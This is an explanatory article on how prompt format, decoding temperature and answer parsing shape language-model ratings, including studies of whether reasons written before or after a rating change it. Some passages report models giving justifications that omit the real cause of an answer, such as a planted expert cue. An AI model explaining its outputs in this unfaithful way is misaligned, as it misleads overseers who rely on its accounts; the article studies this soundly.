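# How prompt format and ill-formed answers affect evaluations of language models

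## How a language model is asked for a rating, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers in psychology, computer science and AI safety often use these models as raters, asking how familiar a word is, whether code meets its specification, or how wrong an act is. They want answers on a fixed scale so that they can average them and compare them with human ratings or those of other models. But the model returns text, which the evaluator has to turn into data. Elicitation is the whole procedure for getting an answer from a model. It includes the prompt (the text that goes in), the settings used to generate the reply, and the rule for interpreting the reply.

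### How a model produces an answer

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the Llama 3 models "picture" is one token and "picnic" is two, "pic" and "nic", according to Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to collecting word ratings from models. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its dictionary (about 128,000 of them for Llama 3). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a text of T tokens as a product:

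P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A language model's probability for each token is conditional on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. A rating is therefore conditional on the words of a justification only when the justification comes before it.

Models usually pick the token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can yield a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If "6" is twice as probable as "5" at temperature 1, it is four times as probable at temperature 0.5, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Conde and colleagues warn that even at temperature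 0, many commercial models do not give exactly the same output every time.

Evaluators do not always control these settings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money. They requested a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but two of the OpenAI models accept only their default of 1.0, and the service that relayed the requests did not report which temperature it had applied.

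Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or the output reaches a length limit. A limit of 20 tokens is enough for a bare number, but an answer that opens with a paragraph of reasoning will be cut off before it reaches the number. Marks and Vollberg used a limit of 20 tokens for one model whose reply should have begun with the number, and 20,000 for the others.

That one model was a base model, which developers have trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text but not to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, usually in a chat format. In practice, most models called instruction-tuned have also been trained on human preferences. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then runs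 on about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

A chat template is software that wraps each message in special tokens marking where it starts and ends and whether it comes from the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly available models, points out that base models are meant to take plain text, whereas instruction-tuned versions work better with the structured format. An evaluator who omits the template for an instruction-tuned model, or applies one to a base model, gives the model input unlike the text it was trained on.

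Models also differ in size, which researchers measure in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A name such as Llama2-7b-Chat gives the model's family (Llama2), size (7 billion parameters) and kind of training (Chat). There is no agreed cutoff between small and large models.

Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write out a long stretch of reasoning before every answer, even when the prompt asks for a number alone. Some providers show this reasoning and others hide it, so the evaluator may see only the number. The reasoning can also use up the length limit before any answer appears.

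### One question, several prompts

Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "On a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong), how wrong is it to break a promise to a friend?" The evaluator also wants the model to justify its rating. The versions below all use this question but differ in the text around it.

- Rating-only: the question, then "Reply with one number and nothing else."
- Rating-first: the question, then "Give the number first, then explain it in two or three sentences."
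- Reason-first: the question, then "Explain your view in two or three sentences, then give the number on a new line."
- Two-step: a first request without any scale, "How wrong is it to break a promise to a friend? Explain your view in two or three sentences." After the model has replied, a second request puts the question with its scale and adds "Reply with one number and nothing else."

Published studies use formats similar to all four. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) uses rating-only and reason-first versions of a survey item about the importance of family, rated from 1 to 4. The reason-first version asks for a step-by-step justification before the number. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses an answer-first prompt, in which the model answers "Yes" or "No" on whether code meets a requirement and then explains why. In *Prompt perturbation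 and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), models grade journal articles, and the prompt asks for only the score to make the results easier to parse.

The rating-first and reason-first versions are one-step prompts, in which a single request covers both the rating and the justification. A two-step prompt uses one request for the reasoning or free answer and a second for the rating or formatted answer. The order can also be reversed, with the rating first and then "Why did you give that rating?" If both requests are in one conversation, the second reply is conditioned on the first, but if they are separate calls, the second includes only what the evaluator copies from the first.

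Papers do not use these words consistently. The question-answering prompt in *PAIR* (2026) tells the model to "Answer in two steps and do BOTH", with a sentence or two of reasoning and then a final answer, all in one reply. By the definition above, that is a one-step, reason-first prompt. *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses two requests. The first asks for a plan and forbids an answer, and the second asks the model to carry out the plan and state its answer. But one of the models, Gemma 2, did not support the conversation format, so the researchers merged the two instructions into one prompt for it. The same nominal condition was therefore two-step for some models and one-step for Gemma 2. To find out what a study tested, readers have to check its prompts, which are usually in an appendix.

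None of the four versions suits a base model, which may continue a question with something other than an answer. Evaluators therefore often use a completion-style prompt, which is unfinished text whose natural continuation is the answer, such as "On a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong), my rating for breaking a promise to a friend is". Marks and Vollberg took this approach with their base model and gave the chat models an ordinary question. The drawback is that the two kinds of model no longer receive the same wording.

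### Reading the reply

A parser is the rule or program that extracts the intended answer from the model's text. Many parsers are short lists of text patterns. The one in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) tries its patterns in a fixed order and takes the first match. For multiple-choice questions, it looks for a letter in a box, then a phrase such as "final answer:", then a letter alone on a line, then a letter at the very end. If no pattern matches, the program marks the extraction as failed and drops the run.

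For ratings, the rule can be even simpler, such as taking the first or last number in the text. Marks and Vollberg took the last number from chat models, which may begin with a preamble, and the first from the base model, whose continuation should start with the rating. The table shows five invented outputs for the promise question and the result of applying each rule to them. The fourth is a reply to the reason-first prompt, and the others are replies to the rating-only prompt.

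| Kind of output | Text | First number | Last number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean answer | "6" | 6 | 6 |
| Answer in prose | "That is fairly serious, because your friend was relying on you. On a scale from 1 to 7 I would call it a six." | 1 | 7 |
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't hold personal moral views, so I can't give a rating." | none | none |
| Truncated answer | "A promise gives a friend something to plan around, and breaking it can do real harm. Still, some promises are" | none | none |
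| Base model that continues with more questions | "2. On the same scale, how wrong is it to read a friend's diary? 3. On the same scale, how wrong is it to" | 2 | 3 |

The refusal and the truncated answer are both unparsable, meaning that the parser recovers no permitted answer from them. Both leave the same blank in the data, but for different reasons. A longer limit would probably have produced a rating from the truncated answer, but it would not have changed the refusal. The prose answer is arguably worse than a blank, because it gives a clear rating of six and the parser records a 1 or a 7, the two ends of the scale. The base model never rated the promise, and the parser took a question number as its rating.

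Researchers often report a valid-answer rate, the share of outputs from which the parser recovers a permitted answer. Here each rule does so for three of the five outputs, or 60%, but reads only one of the three correctly. A strict parser that accepts only a lone digit would score 20% and misread nothing, but it would miss the rating of six. The rate depends on the parser as well as the model, and a high rate does not guarantee that the recovered numbers are right.

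A parser that takes the last number in a reply as the rating suits prompts that ask for reasons first. It is risky when the rating comes first, because the explanation may contain other numbers. Marks and Vollberg found this problem when they rechecked their stored replies. grok-4.3 sometimes answered first and explained afterwards, and the parser had recorded an endpoint of the scale, a sum of money or a confidence value instead of the rating. Small changes in wording or punctuation can also make a parser record the wrong number. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), which examines mathematics tests in several languages, discusses a widely available parser that reads a full stop as the decimal point, although French and German use different separators.

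One remedy is to have another language model interpret the replies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Look at the Text* that, for multiple-choice questions, text-matching patterns must be tailored by hand to each model's style, while a strong commercial model is flexible but expensive and hard to reproduce. They trained a smaller model to read the replies, with separate labels for "no correct answer", refusals and "I do not know". Checking a sample of the parser's results by hand takes less work. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a check of 100 outputs per model, which counted the parser as correct when it returned a missing value for a reply that chose no option.

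Another remedy is constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only outputs in the required format. If the software blocks every token except the digits 1 to 7, every reply is a valid rating, even where the model would otherwise have refused.

### Probability scoring

An evaluator can also skip the generated text. Probability scoring reads the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the permitted options at the point where the answer should appear. If p_k is the probability of the token "k", the evaluator divides by the total for all permitted tokens:

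q_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇)

The rating is then either the option with the highest q_k or the weighted mean, Σ k·q_k. Suppose the model gives 0.06 to "5", 0.30 to "6" and 0.14 to "7", with the other half of the probability on words such as "Breaking" and "I". Dividing by the three digits' total of 0.50 gives 0.12, 0.60 and 0.28, and the weighted mean is 6.16. If the model gave each digit a hundredth of its original probability, the weighted mean would still be 6.16, even though the model would almost never answer with a digit. Probability scoring therefore produces a rating for every item, but the rating doesn't show how likely the model was to answer with a digit.

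Ranking the options by probability became popular because free text from earlier base models was hard to interpret, as Wang and colleagues explain. According to Lambert, the method is still more common for base models, while evaluators of instruction-tuned models usually generate an answer and match it. An instruction-tuned model's first token may have nothing to do with its choice. The Gemma model that Wang and colleagues used, for example, mostly began by repeating the word "Answer:". Some commercial services also do not disclose the token probabilities that the method needs.

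How to read the answer and when to ask for reasons are separate decisions. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) had models predict whether shoppers would act on an offer. In one condition, the researchers read the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" immediately. In another, they read the same probabilities after the model wrote a short rationale. In a third, they asked the model to state a likelihood from 0 to 100, which again requires a parser.

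### The evaluator's choices

The evidence on prompt format and ill-formed answers concerns three choices. The first is how to format the request, which includes whether to ask for a justification, whether it comes before or after the rating, and whether to use one request or two. The second is what to do with unparsable answers, which an evaluator can drop, ask for again, or count as errors or as some fixed value. This choice would matter little if answers were missing at random. But if a model refuses mainly on the acts it would have rated 7, the answers are missing not at random, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, and dropping those answers makes the model look more lenient than it is. The third choice is which models to compare. A base model that produces no readable ratings under a chat-style prompt may produce them under a completion-style one,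 so an evaluator who tries only the chat-style prompt may exclude a model that can give ratings.

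## Theory: what a rating can depend on when a reason is also requested

Part of what the order of rating and reason can do follows from probability theory alone. Let x be the item, such as the question about breaking a promise, r the rating and e the text of the explanation. A model that writes the rating first produces a given pair with probability

p(r, e | x) = p(r | x) · p(e | x, r)

and a model that writes the explanation first produces it with probability

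p(r, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(r | x, e)

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives the same two formulas and calls them predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. With a prompted language model, a single network computes both factors, and the evaluator sets the order in the instructions.

In the rating-first formula, the factor for the rating does not contain e, so nothing in the explanation can have changed the rating. Explanations in the prompt are different. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) notes that the explanations in its worked examples could still influence the answer because they came before it. A request for "the number first, then explain" also comes before the rating, so its effect can differ from that of a rating-only request. Experiments have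 found that merely announcing an explanation can change the rating.

### When both orders should give the same ratings

By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution over ratings and explanations can be factored either way. Summing over all possible explanations gives

p(r | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(r | x, e)

The left side is each rating's share when the rating comes first, and the right side is its share when the reason comes first, averaged over explanations. If both prompts drew on one joint distribution, an evaluator who sampled many replies would get the same mix of ratings from each. This holds for plain sampling at temperature 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that drawing each token from the model's unaltered probabilities gives an exact sample from its distribution over whole texts, and that the other common decoding rules do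 not.

Suppose the model can rate an act "wrong" or "acceptable" and can give one of two explanations. Under the reason-first prompt, it writes about harm with probability 0.7 and about personal autonomy with probability 0.3. After the harm explanation it answers "wrong" with probability 0.9, and after the autonomy explanation with probability 0.2. Multiplying gives the joint distribution:

| Explanation | "Wrong" | "Acceptable" | Total |
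| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Autonomy | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The reason-first prompt yields "wrong" 69% of the time. A rating-first prompt that drew on the same table would also yield 69%. If the evaluator instead finds 50%, with enough samples to rule out chance, the two prompts have induced different distributions. Matching rates would not show that the distributions are the same, because two prompts could both yield 69% and still lead to quite different explanations.

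A model's probabilities under the two prompts need not agree. As *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, a next-token model's left-to-right probabilities fix a single joint distribution. One prompt therefore cannot produce a contradiction, but two prompts supply two sets of probabilities, which can conflict. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) notes that a model that has learned to predict a text in one order may predict it poorly in another, although the chain rule makes the two probabilities equal. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy case in which estimates made in one order put the probability of a two-word sentence at 0.81, while those made in the other order put it at 0.01.

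The distributions are especially likely to differ on problems that need intermediate steps, since a model that must answer first has no written steps to build on. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve mathematics problems, giving the answer either before or after the reasoning. Putting the answer first reduced accuracy by up to 67% in relative terms for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, but by at most 14% for LLaDA, a diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts from a full-length sequence of blanks and fills them in over many passes, so it can fill in the reasoning before the answer even if the answer appears first in the text. The two factorisations therefore describe the order of computation only for models that write from left to right, which includes nearly all the models in the studies discussed here. Moral ratings also may not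 need intermediate steps in the way that arithmetic does.

### Greedy decoding and low temperatures

With greedy decoding, the rating-first and reason-first orders can give opposite ratings even if they share one joint distribution. For example, there might be three possible explanations with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first always leads to "wrong" and the other two always lead to "acceptable". In the rating-first order, "wrong" has probability 0.4 and "acceptable" has 0.6, so greedy decoding picks "acceptable". In the reason-first order, it picks the most probable explanation, which leads to "wrong".

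Temperatures between 0 and 1 have the same effect, but weaker. The table shows the probability of "wrong" in this example when each explanation counts as a single choice.

| Temperature | Rating-first | Reason-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |

At temperature 0.5 the software squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them. In the rating-first order, the probabilities of the two routes to "acceptable" are added before squaring, giving (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36. In the reason-first order, each is squared before adding, giving 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves more generally that lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. So a gap between the orders at temperature 0.5, the setting Marks and Vollberg requested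 for their ratings of wins and losses, does not show that the prompts changed the underlying distribution.

Even the wording of the explanations can change the answer, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step rather than the most probable whole explanation. If both of the 0.3 explanations began with "People" and the 0.4 explanation began with "Breaking", the first token would be "People", with probability 0.6, and the reason-first answer would switch to "acceptable".

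One remedy is to sample many explanations and take the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 explanations per question in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, rose from 56.5% with a single greedy explanation to 74.4%. So on many questions, the greedy explanation led to a different answer from the most common one.

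Probability scoring does not avoid the dependence on a single explanation. After the model has written e, the evaluator reads p(r | x, e), not p(r | x). Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score the quality of texts from 1 to 9 and read the probabilities with and without a brief explanation beforehand. Without an explanation, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark averaged 0.103 on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With one, it averaged 0.039. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the model committing to one line of reasoning. Some narrowing is to be expected even from a single joint distribution, because

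Var(r) = E[Var(r | e)] + Var(E[r | e])

and a reading taken after one explanation leaves out the second term, the variation between explanations. In the harm and autonomy example, with "wrong" coded as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, the total variance is 0.214, of which 0.103 lies between the two explanations. A narrow distribution after an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model would give the same rating again, since on the next run it may write a different explanation.

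### Does disagreement between the orders reveal a hallucination?

Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, proposes testing a model's reliability by asking it each multiple-choice question twice, once requesting the correct option and then the logic, and once requesting the logic and then the option. The test was motivated by a well-known error in which several models said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and then defended the answer. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. Across four models and four datasets, it ranged from 0.658, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on logic questions, to 0.902, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names. In Xie's view, a disagreement suggests that "at least one of the outputs is a hallucination", meaning a plausible but false output, and exposes a weakness in the model's reasoning.

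The first half of this claim is sound for a question with exactly one right option, because two different answers cannot both be right. But the test does not show which one is wrong. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude wrongly said no when it answered before reasoning, and correctly said yes, citing Wole Soyinka, when it answered after reasoning. Asked when to watch out for vampires, it correctly said before reasoning that vampires are not real, but chose "at night" after reasoning about the folklore.

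The second half of the claim is weaker, because disagreement can arise without any difference in what the model computes under the two prompts. Xie does not state the decoding temperature. If the replies were sampled, chance alone would produce disagreements. In the harm and autonomy example, two replies to the same reason-first prompt would differ 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31), only slightly less than the 50% for a reason-first reply and a reply from the rating-first prompt with the 50% rate. To separate the effect of order from chance, an evaluator would have to run each order repeatedly and compare disagreement between orders with disagreement within them. If decoding was greedy, the answer could still flip with one joint distribution and no false statement, as the example with three explanations shows.

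Xie's figures fit this more cautious reading. On the logic questions, Claude scored 0.725 when it answered first and 0.724 when it reasoned first, yet its two answers differed on 13% of the questions. Gains and losses cancelled almost exactly, which could be chance, or the order could have real effects that help on some questions and hurt on others. Xie also reports that models with higher agreement tend to be more accurate, and takes this as support for the test. These correlations are fragile because they rest on only four models per dataset. They are also partly a result of arithmetic, since high accuracy in both orders forces high agreement. On the misspellings task, Claude was right on 88.8% of questions in each order, so its answers had to agree on at least 77.6%.

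The claim does not apply to ratings. If a model rates breaking a promise 5 in one order and 6 in the other, neither number is false. If the difference persisted across repeated samples at temperature 1, it would show that the format affects the measurement, and evaluators would then have to decide which format measures the quantity they want.

### What the rating depends on in a two-step request

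Splitting the request changes the text in the model's context when it gives the rating. The table lists what the rating can depend on in each procedure, besides the model itself and any standing instructions.

| Procedure | Text available when the model gives its rating |
| --- | --- |
| Rating-only | The question |
| One-step, rating-first | The question and the announcement that an explanation must follow |
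| One-step, reason-first | The question, the instructions and the finished explanation |
| Rating, then "Why?" in a later turn | The question |
| Free answer, then rating in the same conversation | The first question, the free answer and the second question |
| Free answer, then rating in a fresh call | The second request and whatever the evaluator copies into it |

A justification requested only in a later turn cannot affect the rating. Unlike with the one-step rating-first prompt, the model is not told beforehand that it will have to justify its rating, so the rating has exactly the same distribution as under a rating-only prompt. The distributions can differ if standing instructions mention the follow-up question, or if the evaluator puts the next item in the same conversation, where the justification for the first item comes before the rating of the second and can influence it.

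Asking for a free answer and then for a rating in the same conversation resembles using a single prompt that asks for the reason first. However, a model may write a different explanation when the prompt also asks for a final number from 1 to 7 than when it mentions no scale. In the two-step format, if x₁ is the first request, e the explanation, x₂ the second request and r the rating, the joint probability of e and r is p(e | x₁) · p(r | x₁, e, x₂).

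In a fresh call, the second factor becomes p(r | x₂, e) unless the evaluator copies in x₁. If the evaluator passes on only the free answer, the original question can affect the rating only through that answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes an older design of this kind, in which a separate model predicts the label from the explanation alone. This makes the explanation a truer account of the label by construction, since the second model has nothing else to base the label on. However, if the free answer is vague, the second call has to supply its own judgment. If the evaluator copies in the question as well, the second call can rate the act afresh and ignore the free answer.

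A follow-up call can also depend on several earlier answers. Xie added a last step in which the model received both the answer-first and the reason-first reply and chose a final answer. On questions where the two replies disagreed, this step was more accurate than the better of the two orders in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, equal in three and worse in two. Its accuracy on these questions ranged from 39% to 62%. Experiments are needed to show how much a second call changes ratings in practice.

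### Justifications written after the rating

An explanation written after the rating comes from p(e | x, r). The model would explain whatever rating was in the text, including one the evaluator had typed in. In the harm and autonomy table, an explanation that follows "wrong" is about harm 91% of the time (0.63 / 0.69), and one that follows "acceptable" is about autonomy 77% of the time (0.24 / 0.31). In this order, the explanation plays no part in producing the rating, even though the match between them would look convincing.

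Sun distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the decision as Y = f(X, U_Y) and the explanation as Z = g(X, Y, U_Z), where X is the prompt and the U terms stand for hidden influences such as the model's biases and the randomness of decoding. An explanation can fit X and Y perfectly but miss U_Y. In the plainest case, a model gives "5" and "6" equal probability and samples 6. Its justification will be about promises and friendship, even though a random number determined that the rating was 6 instead of 5.

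Ye and Durrett measured how often a model's explanations supported its answers and how often they were true to the facts it was given. In one test, InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, answered questions that required combining two statements from a short list about people. When it explained after answering, 95.2% of its explanations supported the answer, but only 51.6% were true to the statements. When it explained first, 64.8% supported the answer and 72.8% were true. For text-davinci-002, a stronger model of the same period, the figures for explaining after answering were 96.4% and 83.2%.

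*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) provides more recent evidence, from answers whose cause was known. Before each multiple-choice question, a sentence claimed that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three small models picked that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers in a separate turn. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth 6.4% did. The cue may still have influenced the computation behind the explanations, and Eftekharizadeh leaves that question open. Either way, someone reading the explanations would not learn the main cause of many of the answers.

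Justifications can still help an observer predict a model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used other language models as the observers. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observers' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy, and they helped more than explanations written by other models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into a wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 cited a principle against active measures when it chose not to act in a dilemma where four men would die, yet it chose to act when the sexes were swapped.

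The order of answer and explanation varied at random in that study, so its results do not isolate justifications written after the answer. The results also concern how a model treats neighbouring cases, and a justification can be informative about that without describing how the model reached a particular rating. Asking for the reason first lets the reason influence the rating but does not guarantee that it does. Sun notes that a coherent chain of reasoning may still rationalise an answer that other factors determined.

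### Reasoning models

For a reasoning model, the visible order is not the whole order, because the reasoning comes first, often between special markers, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. With h for this reasoning, a reply that looks rating-first has the probability

p(h | x) · p(r | x, h) · p(e | x, h, r)

The rating comes before the visible explanation but after the reasoning h, which may already contain the same arguments or a draft of the rating. According to *Reasoning models*, part of OpenAI's developer guide, the company's API does not show the reasoning, so evaluators often cannot check whether it does. Some recent models can also produce visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, so evaluators cannot safely assume that all the reasoning came before the rating.

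Hidden reasoning also affects justifications requested later. OpenAI's guide shows a conversation in which visible messages carry over from one step to the next but the reasoning is discarded. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's instructions for a family of models that anyone can download and run, likewise calls for dropping earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. Under these conventions, a reasoning model asked "Why did you give that rating?" in a new turn no longer has the text that led to the rating and has to reconstruct its reasons from the question and the number. A justification in the same reply as the rating can still draw on the hidden reasoning h.

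An evaluator who compares rating-first and reason-first prompts on a reasoning model may find little difference even if reasons strongly affect its ratings, because the model generates reasoning before its visible answer in both cases. To test a true rating-first order, the evaluator has to turn the reasoning off, where the provider allows it, or use a non-reasoning model.

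## Experiments on whether the rating or the reason comes first

A model's ratings can in principle differ between formats, but only experiments can show how often they do. In the simplest design, researchers give a model the same item several times and change only whether the instructions ask for a rating alone, a rating and then a reason, or a reason and then a rating. If rating-first answers differ from rating-only answers by more than chance, the request for an explanation has affected the ratings. If reason-first answers differ from rating-only answers by even more, the explanation itself probably caused the additional difference.

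### A matched comparison of three formats

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had models play the part of American survey respondents. Their human benchmark was the answers of 843 of the 3,001 people in the original survey, which was about affordable housing. Each prompt gave the model a party (Democrat, Republican or Independent) and a housing situation (renting, paying a mortgage or owning outright). The model then answered questions about two housing projects, one an eighth of a mile from home and the other two miles away. For each, it gave its level of support and its vote in a referendum on scales from 1 to 4.

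The format experiment used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers prepared 90 sets of matched prompts, five for every combination of party, housing situation and question order. They ran each set once in each of three formats: rating-only, rating-first with a brief explanation, and reason-first. Each run produced four answers, so each explanation format had 360 comparisons with the rating-only answers.

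| Model | Format | Less supportive | Same answer | More supportive | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Rating-first | 1.1% | 96.4% | 2.5% | +0.014 |
| Phi-4 14B | Rating-first | 12.5% | 79.4% | 8.1% | −0.044 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Rating-first | 0.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | −0.003 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Reason-first | 18.3% | 79.4% | 2.2% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | Reason-first | 15.3% | 70.3% | 14.4% | −0.011 |
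| Gemma 3 12B | Reason-first | 35.3% | 64.7% | 0.0% | −0.356 |

Reason-first answers differed from rating-only answers in 20.6% of cases for Qwen, 29.7% for Phi and 35.3% for Gemma. Every change in Gemma's answers was towards less support, almost always by one point. About 55 of Phi's 360 answers became less supportive and 52 became more supportive, so its mean hardly moved. An evaluator who compared only the means would have missed that the format changed nearly a third of Phi's answers. This matters for anyone who uses individual answers or compares groups of respondents, because changes that cancel overall may not cancel within each group.

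Some of these disagreements are due to chance. Replies were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and each prompt ran only once per format, so the study does not show how often a model's answer would have changed under the same prompt. In the rating-first results for Qwen and Gemma, chance and the announcement of an explanation together changed at most 3.6% of answers, far fewer than the reason-first prompt did. Even so, reason-first answers may vary more from run to run than rating-only ones, because each run produces a new explanation. This could explain part of Phi's pattern, with its roughly equal movements up and down, but hardly Gemma's, in which all of about 127 changes went the same way.

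Phi also changed 20.6% of its answers when it gave the rating first. In the study's main experiment, Phi's answers to the support questions did not vary in at least half of the groups defined by party, housing situation and question. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the changes, and announcing an explanation probably affected Phi's choices.

The content of the explanations also depended on the order. Using a keyword search, Cai and colleagues found that explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. They caution that their design did not test whether the content of an explanation, such as a mention of distance, caused the choice.

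They also point out that nobody has tested people with the same three formats. Writing a reason first might change people's answers too. The three models are also small by current standards and do not reason before they reply, so the percentages may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### A different answer and a better answer

The housing results show that the format changes the answers, but not which format gives better ones. To find out which format is more accurate, an evaluator has to compare the answers under each format with reference answers, such as the solution to a puzzle or a fact-checker's verdict on a claim.

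No reference answer exists for how strongly an imaginary Republican homeowner supports a housing project, or for how wrong it is to break a promise. An evaluator can still check whether a model's ratings agree with people's and whether they stay the same when the request is repeated, but neither check measures accuracy. A model that answers 4 to every question is perfectly stable. If a model's ratings match the average American's, they describe American opinion well, but the match does not show that the opinion is right or that it is the model's own.

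Ratings of text quality lie in between. Researchers usually treat the average of several human ratings as the reference, although the raters disagree. They often report a correlation, which measures how similarly the model and the raters order the texts. Correlation is unaffected by the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rates every text two points too low can still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

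### Tasks with a reference answer

*Thinking Out of Order* reports that an ordinary left-to-right model's accuracy fell sharply when it had to answer mathematics problems before working them out. Results on judging and reading tasks are more mixed.

Ye and Durrett set the order through worked examples instead of instructions. Each prompt contained 6 to 32 solved problems, with a short explanation either before or after each answer, and the model continued the pattern. They tested four models on three tasks. The first was a set of artificial puzzles about who knows whom. The second consisted of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs mixed in. The third was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each order.

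| Model | Puzzles | Two-paragraph questions | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT (base model) | 40.2 / 29.6 | 43.3 / 52.6 | 43.4 / 39.3 |
| GPT-3 (base model) | 51.3 / 47.1 | 48.7 / 54.1 | 48.7 / 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 53.6 / 58.5 | 51.5 / 58.2 | 59.4 / 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 81.1 / 86.9 | 77.2 / 82.4 | 69.4 / 75.6 |

Explaining first gave higher accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations. It helped all four models on the two-paragraph questions, where the main difficulty is finding the right facts. On the sentence pairs it lowered accuracy for three of the four, and InstructGPT lost almost 18 points. One plausible reason is that an answer given after a bad explanation carries over its mistakes. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, did better with the explanation first on every task. Ye and Durrett declined to draw a conclusion from this, because OpenAI had not published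 how the model differed from InstructGPT. The model's gain on the sentence pairs is also uncertain, as accuracy varied by several points with the choice of worked examples.

Modern evaluators more often state in the instructions whether the rating or the reason comes first. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of political statements from 0 to 100. They counted ratings above 50 as "true" and compared them with the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. They expected that a model giving its score first would write an explanation to match, while a model writing its explanation first could reason through the question before scoring. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, accuracy was 62.9% when the score came first and 64.9% when the explanation did.

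This difference of two percentage points amounts to about 25 of the 1,267 statements in the test set. The prompts differed in more than order. The score-first prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, while the explanation-first prompt required a "thorough analysis" and did not allow a score until it was complete. The explanation-first replies were about 2.7 times as long, judging by the token counts Pelrine and colleagues give for this dataset. The gain could therefore have come from longer explanations, and testing this would require explanations of similar length in both orders.

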